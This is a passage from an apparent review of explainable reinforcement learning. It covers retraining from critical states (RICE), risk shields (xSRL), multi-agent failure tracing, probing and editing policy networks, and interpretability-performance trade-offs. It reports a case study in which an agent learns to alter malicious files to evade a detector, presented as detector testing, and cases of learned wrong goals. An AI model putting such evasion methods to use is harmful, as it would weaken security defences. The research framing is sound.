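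The problem doesn't always arise. In one simulated drive that ended in a crash, the simplified mask marked the moment the car cut across two lanes into another car's path. But Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty. An agent may already have learned the best action for a critical state, in which case more practice there won't improve it much.

### Restarting training from critical states

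The original repair method in *StateMask* restarts training only from critical states. RICE mixes these with ordinary starting points:

1. With probability p, the current agent's original policy plays an episode, the mask picks the most critical state in it, and the next training episode starts from that state. Otherwise, training starts from the beginning as usual.
2. The agent continues to learn with PPO and gets a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

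A network f̂ learns to copy the outputs of a fixed, randomly initialised network f, and its error measures how unfamiliar a state is. The bonus is λ‖f(s′) − f̂(s′)‖², where s′ is the new state and λ scales the bonus. The error is large for states the agent has rarely visited, so the bonus is large there and shrinks as they become familiar.

A case study shows why the mixture matters. The agent's task is to alter malicious files so that a detector no longer recognises them, which developers can use to test and strengthen the detector. Each success rate comes from 500 runs:

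| Further training | Where the test started | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Normal start | 33.8% |
| More PPO | Normal start | 38.8% |
| From critical states only | Critical states | 50.8% |
| From critical states only | Normal start | 36.2% |
| From a mixture | Normal start | 58.4% |
| From a mixture, with the novelty bonus | Normal start | 68.2% |

The agent trained only from critical states did well when the test also started from those states, but it improved little on the full task. Across all the tasks, a p of 0.25 or 0.5 generally worked best.

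Cheng and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for their method. The gap between the retrained agent and the best possible one has an upper bound that is smaller when the restarts cover the states the best policy would visit. This guarantee depends on the assumption that a policy with a higher return covers those states at least as well as one with a lower return, which isn't always true. In Bastani and colleagues' corridor, a policy that nearly always goes right gets a far higher return than one that nearly always goes left, but it hardly ever visits the left side, where the best policy goes.

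### How much the explanation adds

The RICE experiments include a control that most work on repair lacks, in which the researchers kept the mixed restarts and the novelty bonus but chose the "critical" states at random from those the agent had visited. The table shows average final rewards, where higher is better, except in the last row, which shows the percentage of successes.

| Task | Before | More PPO | Critical states only | Mixture, random states | Mixture, mask's states |
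|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,652 | 3,649 | 3,664 |
| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,967 | 3,970 | 3,983 |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.45 | −3.11 | −2.66 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,085 | 2,132 | 2,139 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 14.4 | 14.9 | 14.5 | 15.1 | 16.6 |
| Network defence | −23.6 | −23.6 | −27.0 | −25.9 | −20.0 |
| Driving | 10.3 | 13.4 | 7.6 | 11.7 | 17.0 |
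| Malware detection test | 42.2 | 49.3 | 50.1 | 48.6 | 57.5 |

RICE had the best average in every task. It beat the repair method from *StateMask*, which made the agent worse in network defence and driving. It also beat JSRL, in which the old policy guides a new one through the early part of training episodes.

The explanation's contribution varied widely between tasks. In the four simulated robot tasks, random restarts achieved 86% to 94% of RICE's total improvement, and in Hopper the remaining difference was smaller than the spread between runs. In mining, driving and the malware test, random restarts achieved only 21% to 42% of the improvement, and in network defence they lowered the score. The driving and network results are the best evidence that choosing the right restart states matters. The malware difference is less certain because it is about as large as the spread between runs.

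Even this control doesn't equalise the total effort, because the mask has to be trained and random restarts don't need one. Training the mask took about three and a half hours for Hopper and 25 hours for driving. A developer with a fixed budget could spend those hours on further ordinary training instead.

The scores also measure nominal performance. The retrained agents faced the same tasks as before, so the experiments don't show that they would cope better with a heavier robot or a faulty sensor.

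RICE needs a simulator that can return to a saved state and an agent that is already fairly good. In Mountain Car, the original agent was still stuck near its starting point after a million training steps. Its episodes contained no useful critical states, so RICE was equivalent to training with the novelty bonus alone.

### Asking why

RICE gives the agent more practice in critical states and relies on trial and error for improvement, without establishing why the agent fails there. In the malware task, the researchers did look for a reason, and the resulting repair was more effective.

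The agent often repeated one action several times and received a similar reward each time, while the mask rated only the first repetition as important. This mismatch led the researchers to inspect the reward formula. At each step, the formula compared the detector's current score with its score at the start of the episode, so the agent kept earning rewards for a single improvement. The researchers changed the formula to compare consecutive steps and tripled the intermediate rewards. A new agent trained with these rewards succeeded 72.0% of the time, compared with 42.2% under the old ones.

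That is better than the 57.5% RICE achieved by retraining the agent with the faulty reward. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the diagnosis, because the researchers also changed the size of the rewards, and someone might have found the flaw just by reading the formula. But the mask gave them a reason to look for a flaw, as the decision tree did in Pong.

### xSRL: mapping risk and overriding actions

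Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in the subtitle of *xSRL*, "Safety as a Product of Explainability". Their method explains an agent's overall behaviour and its risk in individual states, then uses the risk estimates to override dangerous actions.

The local explanation consists of two numbers for each state and action. Q_task predicts future reward, and Q_risk predicts the cost of future safety violations:

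Q_risk(s, a) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

Here c is the cost at each step. If a collision has a cost of 1, γ is 0.9, and the agent has a 50% chance of crashing three steps from now and no other risk, then Q_risk is 0.5 × 0.9³, or about 0.36. Separate networks learn both numbers from the agent's observed behavior, so the method works without access to the policy's internals.

xSRL's global explanation is a graph based on CAPS, an earlier method by the same group. CAPS sorts the states from recorded episodes into clusters and describes each one in English, using phrases that the user supplies. Arrows between the clusters show the agent's actions and how likely each transition is. xSRL adds the average reward and risk estimates to each cluster.

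The patch is a shield that checks each action before the agent takes it. If the estimated risk, Q_risk, is above a threshold, a separate safety policy chooses the action instead. The original policy needs no retraining, but the safety policy and the risk estimator do need to be trained. The graph then labels each action as a task decision or a safety decision, depending on which policy usually makes it.

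The main tests used Navigation 2, in which an agent has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They measured safety as the share of the maximum episode length during which the agent acts safely. When an adversary interfered with the agent's actions in half of the selected high-risk states, the unpatched agent's safety fell by about 72%. Shefin and colleagues plot the patched agents' results as curves but don't give matching percentages. Safety fell most for the unpatched agent and least for the agent with a safety policy from AdvExRL, an earlier method. This policy had learned to behave as differently as possible from one that seeks out violations.

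That test probably favours the patch, because the researchers used the graph's risk estimates to choose where to interfere, and the shield relies on the same estimator. A state that the estimator wrongly rates as safe would be less likely to appear in the test or trigger the shield.

### How faithful and useful the graph is

The graph predicted the unpatched agent's action correctly 63.4% of the time in normal conditions and 42.8% under attack. For the patched agents, accuracy fell to between 32% and 34%. The paper's introduction reports a risk-estimation error below 33.5%, but only the AdvExRL agent achieved that. The other agents' errors ranged from 43.1% to 62.8%. The explanations were therefore often inaccurate for the patched agents.

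In their user study, Shefin and colleagues divided 270 people among nine conditions, each pairing one of three types of explanation with one of three safe agents. Participants watched videos and answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky state, why it had acted as it did, and whether it would reach its goal safely.

| Explanation | Correct answers, unpatched agents under attack | Correct answers, safe agents |
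|---|---|---|
| Risk and reward numbers only | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph only | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| xSRL, with both | 60.4% | 77.4% |

The graph seems to have helped more than the numbers alone. Adding the numbers to the graph made no difference for the unpatched agents and gave about ten more correct answers out of 270 for the safe ones, which could easily be chance. The reported results also contain an error, because the separate scores for the three safe agents with the graph alone (80%, 40.2% and 73.3%) average 64.5%, not 73.7%. If the separate scores are right, xSRL's advantage is larger than reported.

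Participants also had to pick the safer of two agents, one of them patched. On average, 84% chose correctly with the graph alone, 81% with xSRL and 70% with the numbers alone. But they had already seen videos in which the unpatched agent failed under attack and the patched one succeeded, so they could have answered without understanding the explanations.

### Safety as a product of explainability

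The xSRL results don't establish that explainability made the agent safer. The shield needs the risk estimator and the safety policy, but it would override the same actions even if nobody looked at the graph. Two of the three safety methods in the experiments were developed as separate safety policies in earlier work on safe reinforcement learning. The third trains one agent for both the task and safety, so it isn't a patch added to an existing policy.

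The graph could still help a developer notice that an agent needs a shield, or choose a better threshold. To test this, researchers could give two groups of developers the same agent, safety tools and working time, but show the graph to only one group. They could then compare the repaired agents under conditions that neither group had seen. The main xSRL experiments do not include this kind of control.

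RICE provides better evidence for the narrower claim that information about critical states can make further training more effective in some tasks. The method did not require anyone to understand the explanation. A faithful explanation of an agent's weaknesses can also help an attacker, and *StateMask* lists both attack and repair among its uses.

### Tracing a failure through a team

When several agents work together, the first one to behave strangely may be reacting to another's failure. In *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) try to identify the agent where the failure began, which they call Patient-0.

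Their first stage monitors each agent separately. It measures how strongly the agent is committed to its preferred action a\*, using J(o) = −log π(a\* | o), where o is what the agent observes. It then changes the observation by a small amount η and compares the result with a straight-line prediction:

remainder = J(o + η) − [J(o) + ∇J(o) · η]

Suppose J is 0.10, the slope predicts a rise to 0.15, and the actual value is 0.35. The remainder is the difference, 0.20. A large remainder means that J curves sharply around this observation, so a small change could affect the agent disproportionately. This is similar to Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's curvature test. The first agent whose remainder goes well beyond its normal range is the initial suspect.

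The second stage checks whether another agent could have caused the alarm. It uses a network that estimates each agent's return from the whole team's actions, and calculates how sensitive agent i's estimate is to agent j's action. If g is the gradient of agent i's predicted loss with respect to that action and H is the matrix of second derivatives, the key quantity is

D = gᵀHg

When D is positive, the loss curves upwards in the most sensitive direction, so the influence of agent j's deviations grows with their size. The method adds up agent j's recent abnormal behaviour when D is positive. It moves from the suspect to the agent with the strongest such influence, and repeats this until it finds no stronger source or would revisit an agent.

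In one five-agent episode, the experimenters interfered with agent 3 from steps 5 to 8. Agent 1 set off the first alarm at step 7, and the second stage correctly traced the failure to agent 3.

The tests used Simple Spread, where agents must spread out over a set of landmarks, and a small battle in the strategy game StarCraft II. MADDPG and HATRPO are algorithms for training teams of agents.

| Task | Algorithm | First suspect correct | Correct after tracing back |
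|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | MADDPG | 95.7% | 98.6% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | HATRPO | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | MADDPG | 88.1% | 92.8% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | HATRPO | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| StarCraft II, 3 agents | MADDPG | 84.0% | 88.2% |
| StarCraft II, 3 agents | HATRPO | 94.8% | 98.3% |

These rates are far above chance, which is a third with three agents and a fifth with five. Shefin and colleagues give no other baseline because, they argue, earlier methods solve different problems. But it would be worth trying a simple one that checks which agent first took an action its own policy would almost never choose. This might identify the source just as well, since the experimenters caused each failure by replacing an agent's action with a harmful one, and the first stage already has access to every agent's policy. It wouldn't work for failures that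 come from the policy itself, but these experiments didn't include any.

Another experiment tested whether the method can identify when one agent strongly influences another. The researchers made equally strong changes to an agent's action at two moments in the same episode, one that the method rated influential and one that it rated harmless. In Simple Spread, the change at the influential moment destabilised the other agent for longer in 71% to 82% of pairs. In StarCraft II, the figures were only 54.5% and 59.7%, compared with 50% by chance.

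A comparison based on the team's reward agreed with the method's ratings in just 48% to 62% of pairs. Shefin and colleagues conclude that reward misses weaknesses that their measure reveals. But many of these weaknesses may have little effect on the team's performance, especially since the measure of instability comes from the same remainder that the method uses to raise alarms.

The method assumes that each failure has a single source. The researchers haven't used it to repair a team, and finding the source wouldn't necessarily show which agent to repair. In the five-agent example, agent 3 failed only because the experimenters had taken over its actions, so retraining its policy might not help. Making agent 1 less sensitive to a teammate's errors could be more useful.

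## Reading the internals of trained policy networks

Tracing a failure to one agent or one moment doesn't show what the network was computing at the time. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to learn this by studying what the parts of the trained network do, without changing the network.

Reading a policy network starts with its activations, the numbers its units compute while turning an observation into an action. In a convolutional network, which processes images, the activations form grids called channels. Each grid roughly matches the layout of the screen, so a channel might have high values wherever there is a coin.

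A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a quantity, such as the height of the ball in Pong, from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is in the network, but the agent may not use it. In ordinary Pong, a probe for the ball might even work by reading activations that track the opponent's paddle. Researchers therefore also use causal interventions, changing some activations while the network is running and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted.

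### Object detectors in CoinRun

An early example is *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which studied a network that played CoinRun. The network received one small image at a time, had no memory, and produced an action and an estimate of its chance of finishing the level. The researchers grouped the activations of one middle layer into eight features and calculated how each feature raised or lowered that estimate. Many features detected objects, such as coins, enemies and circular saws.

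This analysis helped explain individual mistakes. In one level, a passing enemy briefly hid a saw, and the agent jumped too far and hit the saw. In another, the estimate rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a shape in the background for a coin.

To test their interpretation of the features, the researchers edited the network's weights to try to stop it from detecting saws. The share of levels it failed because of saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. But when they made the saws invisible to the original network, it failed 32.20% of levels because of saws. The edit had only about 40% of the effect of hiding the saws, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them that the analysis missed.

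Hilton and colleagues also varied the number of training levels. The table shows averages over two networks for each number of levels, and over two researchers' ratings of the features.

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

"Understanding RL Vision" proposes a "diversity hypothesis", which holds that readable features tend to appear where the training data are varied enough. A network trained on only 100 levels seemed to memorise how long each level lasted, and its features picked out irrelevant background objects. The paper argues that varied training pushes a network to learn features that also work on new levels, and that only features this general are likely to be readable. If this is right, networks that cope well with new levels also tend to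 be easier to interpret.

The evidence is weak, as the researchers acknowledge. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other rated 8.75%. The raters could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. An interpretable coin detector also doesn't show that the agent is pursuing the coin, because the coin was always at the end of the level, as it was during training in the goal-misgeneralisation experiment.

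### Moving a maze agent's goal

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines an agent that had learned the wrong goal. During training, a piece of cheese was always near the top-right corner of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

A model using three distances partly predicted the agent's choice. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes split, it was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after controlling for walking distance, which suggests that the agent responds to cheese that looks close, even if the route to it is long.

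About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels appeared to track the cheese. The researchers replaced the activations in these channels with those from a different maze. This changed the agent's preferred action at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carried the cheese's location, though they also had some other influence.

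Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent to the matching place in the maze. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels was slightly more effective, but moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

These edits gave the researchers partial control over the agent, but the two that should have corrected its misgeneralised goal failed. Subtracting the pattern of activations that the cheese produced made the agent less likely to go to the cheese, but adding the pattern didn't make it more likely to. Adding a similar pattern for the corner attracted the agent there, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away.

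### Finding plans in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets on a small grid. The player can't pull a box back, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a type of network that plays the game well and improves when it gets extra time before its first move. This looks like planning, even though DRC is model-free, meaning it has no built-in component for predicting what an action will do.

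Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC network. The network had three layers and ran through them three times before each move. Each layer's memory held 32 activations for every square of the board.

The researchers trained probes to answer two questions about each square: from which direction will the agent next step onto it, and in which direction will the agent next push a box off it? The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. A probe gives each answer k the score

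l_k = w_k · g

where g is the list of activations at the square and w_k is a list of learned weights. It chooses the answer with the highest score.

A probe given the final layer's activations for a square and its neighbours identified 87% to 88% of the squares that the agent would later enter from each direction. A probe given the same patch of the raw board identified only 26% to 29%. Most of the computation that predicted the route therefore took place in the network rather than in the probe.

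To change the plan, Bush and colleagues added an answer's weights to the activations:

g′ = g + w_k

Suppose a square has only two activations, (1, 1), and the weights are (3, 0) for "up" and (0, 2) for "never". The scores are 3 and 2, so the plan is "up". Adding the "never" weights to the activations changes them to (1, 3). The scores are now 3 and 6, so the plan becomes "never".

They tried this on levels where a short and a long route lead to the same result and the agent normally takes the short one. They added "never" along the short route and the correct direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table compares interventions that use the probes' weights with ones that use random numbers of similar size, on 200 levels of each kind.

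| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely from one set of random numbers to another. The clearest evidence comes from the box's route in the third layer, where random edits almost never worked. The targeted edits also marked only the first square of the long route, so the agent had to work out the rest. This supports the view that these edits changed the agent's plan and not just its next move.

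The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists mainly of examples. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down a corridor, which would have blocked the agent's way, and then switched to a longer route. The researchers also found signs of planning in another type of network and, more tentatively, in a simplified Pac-Man. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

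### How the plans grow

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the plans without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels of another three-layer DRC network and labelled 59 of them path channels. Some of these represent pushing a box in a single direction. If a "right" channel is active at a square, the agent will push a box right from there. Others represent the agent's own movement in a single direction, or combine several directions.

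The researchers then examined the kernels, small grids of weights that calculate a square's new activation from those around it. They describe a procedure with four parts:

1. **Starting.** Kernels that respond to the image activate path channels around the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. **Extending.** Other kernels lengthen these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour straight lines, because the weights for turning are smaller.
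3. **Pruning.** Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
4. **Choosing.** When two directions compete at the same square, the more active one suppresses the other.

Suppose a box is on the first square of a five-square corridor and its target is on the fifth. The "right" channel becomes active at the first square, because of the box, and at the fourth, because of the target. If the activity spreads one square inward from each end, the second and third squares become active too, and the route is complete.

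Separate long-term channels store moves for later. They are useful when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, because they can store the plan for the second box without interfering with the plan for the first.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested their channel labels by erasing the information the channels carried over from earlier moves. Erasing it from the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing it from the other 37 channels lowered the share by 10.5%. Part of that difference comes from there being more path channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the share by 41.3%.

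They also edited the channels to change the agent's chosen action. Editing the box-movement channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a probe. Editing the channels for the agent's own movements worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for a probe. They attribute these low figures to the channels mattering only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Editing the channels that hold the immediate next action worked up to 99.7% of the time, but this is less informative because those channels come just before the network's output.

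According to the researchers, the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan. A probe can therefore learn a shortcut, as the Pong agents did.

The account of the network is incomplete. The researchers couldn't label 21 of the channels, and the 10.5% drop shows that channels outside the plan also matter. However, they found the same kinds of kernel and the same competition between directions in four other networks they had trained separately. This partly answers the concern that an explanation may apply to only one trained agent, although all the networks had the same design.

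The mechanism also shows that inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour can be misleading. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because that route's two ends meet sooner, and the researchers used this fact to make it choose a longer one. The path activations don't get weaker as a route gets longer, but an observer might assume that the agent compares the routes' lengths, because it loses 0.1 points with each move and usually takes the shorter route.

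### Failures on unfamiliar levels

Knowing how the network plans helped Bush and colleagues predict when it would fail. They designed levels with one box at the entrance to a corridor and another at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearest target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. If the network plans backwards from the far end, it should need more time to detect the blockage in a longer corridor.

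To solve at least half the levels, the agent needed no forced pauses for corridors of length 2, one for length 4, two for length 10 and three for length 14. During these pauses, the probes showed the plan extending backwards towards the entrance until the agent changed its first move.

In a similar set of 200 levels, the agent solved none without extra time. The researchers then edited its plan, either by marking the entrance as a square it would step onto or by changing the direction it would push the first box. Both edits let the agent solve levels it had failed, but their effects varied by layer. In the second layer, marking the entrance worked well, but redirecting the box was no better than a random edit.

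The edits are good evidence about what caused the failures, but they are a poor general repair because someone has to know the right move for each level. When given more time, the agent solved most of the levels without anyone reading its plan.

Taufeeque and colleagues found a repair that doesn't require a solution for each level. Their network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. When they multiplied the kernels that extend paths by 1.4, longer paths stayed stable and the agent solved a 40-by-40 level. This change follows directly from the mechanism they had found, and it would have been hard to guess from the agent's score. But one solved level isn't enough to tell how often the repair works, or whether it makes the agent worse on ordinary boards.

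### What a capable agent must encode

The Sokoban network's kernels contain part of a world model, a description of how actions change the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must encode such a model, however it was trained.

The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states, fixed rules and at least two actions, where every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the full state and receives a goal as part of its input. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as "reach the workshop, then pick up the tool", or a choice between such sequences.

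The agent's chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door 70% of the time. The researcher asks the robot to make either "the door opens at most k times in 100 pushes" or "it opens more than k times" come true, and makes the two options start with different actions. A competent robot will pick "more than k" when k is small and switch when k is around 70. The switching point gives an estimate of the probability.

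If P is the true probability of moving from one state to another after an action, and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The estimate must become more accurate as the agent handles longer sequences or fails less often. If the probability being estimated is 0.5 and the agent achieves half the best possible success rate on goals of up to 101 sub-goals, the estimate is off by at most 0.1. Even an unreliable agent must therefore encode an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals.

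Rare events are an exception. If an event has a probability of 0.01, the same agent's error could be about 0.02, so the recovered model might omit the event altogether, which is a serious gap if the event is a collision. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is good only at goals for the next step need not encode any useful model.

The theorem shows that the policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment's rules. It doesn't show where the network stores that information or whether the network uses it to plan, so it doesn't make it possible to recover an agent's reasons. The method uses only the agent's choices, which means two networks that always act alike would yield the same model even if they computed their actions differently.

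The theorem also explains little about the Pong shortcut. An ordinary Pong agent has one fixed goal, so a researcher can't offer it these choices. Because the theorem assumes fixed rules, an agent could meet its conditions and still fail when the opponent behaves differently.

### Steering a robot through words

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) tried to control much larger networks. To make a vision-language-action model, developers take a network trained on images and text and train it further to produce robot movements from an instruction and a camera image.

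Part of each layer multiplies fixed lists of numbers, called value vectors, by activations and adds up the results. The researchers listed the words that each value vector would make more probable if it were the network's final output. In a sample of vectors, recognisable themes were about as common after the robot training as before it, although the network now produced only movements. Their test for a theme was lenient, since only four of a vector's top 30 words had to share a pattern.

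They then selected groups of vectors associated with words such as "fast" or "slow" and set their activations to a fixed high value. They tested OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model, on ten simulated tasks. The "fast" groups made the robot's hand move 27.73% further than the "slow" groups on average, but the size of the effect varied greatly with the settings.

The researchers also tested a smaller model, π0-FAST, on a real robot arm, running each version ten times. The "low" edit produced the lowest paths when the arm carried a toy penguin to a basket, and the "slow" edit produced the slowest movements when it carried a toy seal to a plate. Adding the same words to the instruction had less effect, and editing random vectors made little difference. But the "high" and "fast" edits gave about the same results as no edit. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already have treated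 its normal movements as high and fast.

The speed test was also less direct than the height test. To compare the versions under the same conditions, the researchers calculated every version's movements but had the arm carry out only the unedited ones. The edited model produced smaller movements at each step, but the test did not show how the arm would have behaved if it had followed them. The researchers had also trained the model on demonstrations at different heights and speeds, so the edits may only have selected between behaviours already in its training data.

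A word's meaning may not match its effect on the robot. Häon and colleagues warn that one group of vectors can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a vector associated with "up" in one model or task may do something else in another. An edit that works on one robot therefore needs retesting after further training or a change of task.

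## What explainability costs in performance

Studying the inside of a network doesn't change how the agent acts, so it doesn't lower the agent's return. Replacing the network with a tree, formula or program that people can read might lower it. Researchers disagree about how often this happens and how much return is lost.

### Two positions

One position is that a readable policy has to give up some performance. Yi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Interpretability and Performance in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the trade-off as intrinsic and illustrate it with a linear policy. This kind of policy estimates the return from an action as a weighted sum

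Q(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃ + …

where each x is a feature of the situation or the action and each θ is its weight. Anyone can see how much a feature adds. But suppose that a medicine works best at a moderate dose. A weighted sum can only rise or fall steadily with the dose, so it will always recommend the highest or the lowest one. A neural network can represent the peak in the middle, but its weights don't show what each feature contributes.

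The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disagreed in 2019, arguing that people often assume this trade-off without showing that it exists. Some results in reinforcement learning support her view. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin showed in 2022 that a small decision tree can always solve a certain kind of maze optimally, and Mania and colleagues found in 2018 that linear policies can control simulated robots. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues cite both results in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), but object that Mansour and colleagues assume the tree is readable. The tree's tests compare weighted sums of several inputs with a threshold, which makes them harder to follow than ordinary tests of one input.

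The two positions are closer than they sound. Readable policies are a subset of all policies, so

best return of any readable policy ≤ best return of any policy

The two maxima can be equal, as in the mazes, but a few such cases don't show that they usually are. In practice, the size of the gap in a given task matters, and so does whether training finds a policy close to either maximum.

### Three separate costs

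When a tree replaces a network, the change in return mixes two costs. Let J_all be the best return that any policy could achieve, J_class the best return of any tree of the permitted size, and J_tree the return of the tree that the developer actually has. Then

J_all − J_tree = (J_all − J_class) + (J_class − J_tree)

The first bracket is the return lost by choosing from a smaller class of policies. The second is the return lost by failing to find the best policy in that class, which includes losses in distillation. If the best unrestricted policy has a return of 100, the best small tree 90 and the trained tree 75, the restriction to small trees loses 10 and imperfect training loses 15. Better training can reduce only the second loss.

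Researchers rarely know J_all or J_class, so they compare the tree with a trained network. In this example, the tree seems to lose only 5 points if the network scores 80, but seems to be an improvement if the network scores 60. A readable policy can therefore beat the network it imitates without contradicting the inequality above.

Explainable agents also take human effort to build, which the return doesn't measure. SCoBots scored about as well as pixel agents after the same short training, but people had chosen the relations between objects and, for some agents, removed misleading concepts. Robust training can lower the return in normal conditions too, so a developer who wants an agent to be both readable and robust may have to accept a loss of performance for each.

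### Measuring readability without people

User studies take time, and their results depend on the participants and the task. Kohler and colleagues therefore looked for measures that a computer can calculate. They started from simulatability, Zachary Lipton's term for how easily a person could work through a model by hand, and used two substitutes for it:

- **Time per action** stands for the effort of working out a single decision.
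- **Program size in bytes** stands for the effort of reading the whole policy.

A decision tree can contain far more tests than it needs to choose an action. A full tree with ten levels of tests has 1,023 tests, but choosing an action takes only ten of them.

Raw running times would be misleading because a software library may carry out many of a network's multiplications at once. Kohler and colleagues first "unfold" every policy into plain Python that performs one operation at a time. One of their unfolded policies drives the underpowered car in MountainCar. It calculates three scores from the position p and the velocity v, and takes the action with the highest:

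- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- don't push: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

At p = −0.5 and v = 0.01, the scores are about −0.22, −0.30 and 0.52, so the policy pushes the car right. If the car is instead rolling left at v = −0.02, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the policy pushes it left. Both times it pushes the car the way it is already moving, which builds up speed for the climb.

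Without unfolding, policies of the same type got almost the same readability scores regardless of size, although earlier user studies had found that size matters.

Neither measure accounts for meaning. A processor compares "height of the ball" with a threshold as fast as it compares "feature 13". The INTERPRETER program that subtracted days from nitrogen would do well on both, even though that subtraction makes little sense to a farmer.

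### No type of policy wins everywhere

Kohler and colleagues distilled existing networks into 15 variants, which were different sizes of linear policies, ordinary trees, trees that test weighted sums, and much smaller neural networks. They produced about 40,000 policies across 16 tasks: eight simple control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games with lists of objects as input. For the final comparison, they ran the best-scoring policy of each type for another 100 episodes.

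On the simple control problems, the distilled policies almost always matched the original networks. On the robot tasks and Atari games, they did worse on average. Small networks tended to score best on the simple control problems, and trees on the Atari games. A small network gave the best balance between return and readability in LunarLander, and a tree did in Pong, whichever measure of readability the researchers used.

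An invented example shows why there may be no single winner:

| Policy | Return | Program size |
|---|---|---|
| Linear policy | 70 | 300 bytes |
| Decision tree | 85 | 900 bytes |
| Small network | 95 | 2,500 bytes |

None of the three policies beats another on both return and size. A fourth policy with a return of 80 and a size of 1,200 bytes would be easy to reject, since the tree is better on both. The choice among the three depends on the use; if any return below 90 means a crash, only the network is acceptable.

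Simplifying a policy didn't always lower its return. In LunarLander, policies could become more readable up to a point without losing return, and in Pong only fairly readable policies solved the game. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can guard against overfitting.

The number of inputs seems to matter a great deal. Some fairly readable policies solved Pong, which has 20 inputs, and HalfCheetah, which has 17, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180. The experiment doesn't show whether small policies can't play Seaquest well or distillation failed to find one that can. The results also depend on the score that counts as solving a task, and the researchers adjusted some thresholds. For Hopper, they lowered the usual threshold from 3,800 to 2,000 because one of the available networks scored only 2,200.

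### What human studies add

Kohler and colleagues validated their measures by comparing them with earlier user studies, in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models based on equations. Those studies were about classification models, so they didn't test whether people could follow an agent through a whole episode.

The agreement is also only partial. Time per action favoured trees over neural networks, as the user studies did, but program size sometimes favoured a network over a tree with a similar number of parameters. Kohler and colleagues defend this result with Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to read than a very deep tree. That may be true, but it's a claim about what people find easy to read, so it needs to be tested with people.

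In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) acknowledge that people may find a larger tree more readable than a smaller one if the larger tree's features are easier to understand. People can also misjudge their own understanding, as in the ACTER study, so a useful test would ask participants to predict what an agent will do in unfamiliar situations and compare their answers with those of people given a different explanation or none.

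### SILVER and ReShap

SILVER, which Li, Siddique and Cao introduced in 2025, builds a readable policy from Shapley values, which are each input's share of the credit for an action. It groups states with similar Shapley values, finds states on the borders between groups, and fits a simple formula to them. The original method handled only tasks with two actions.

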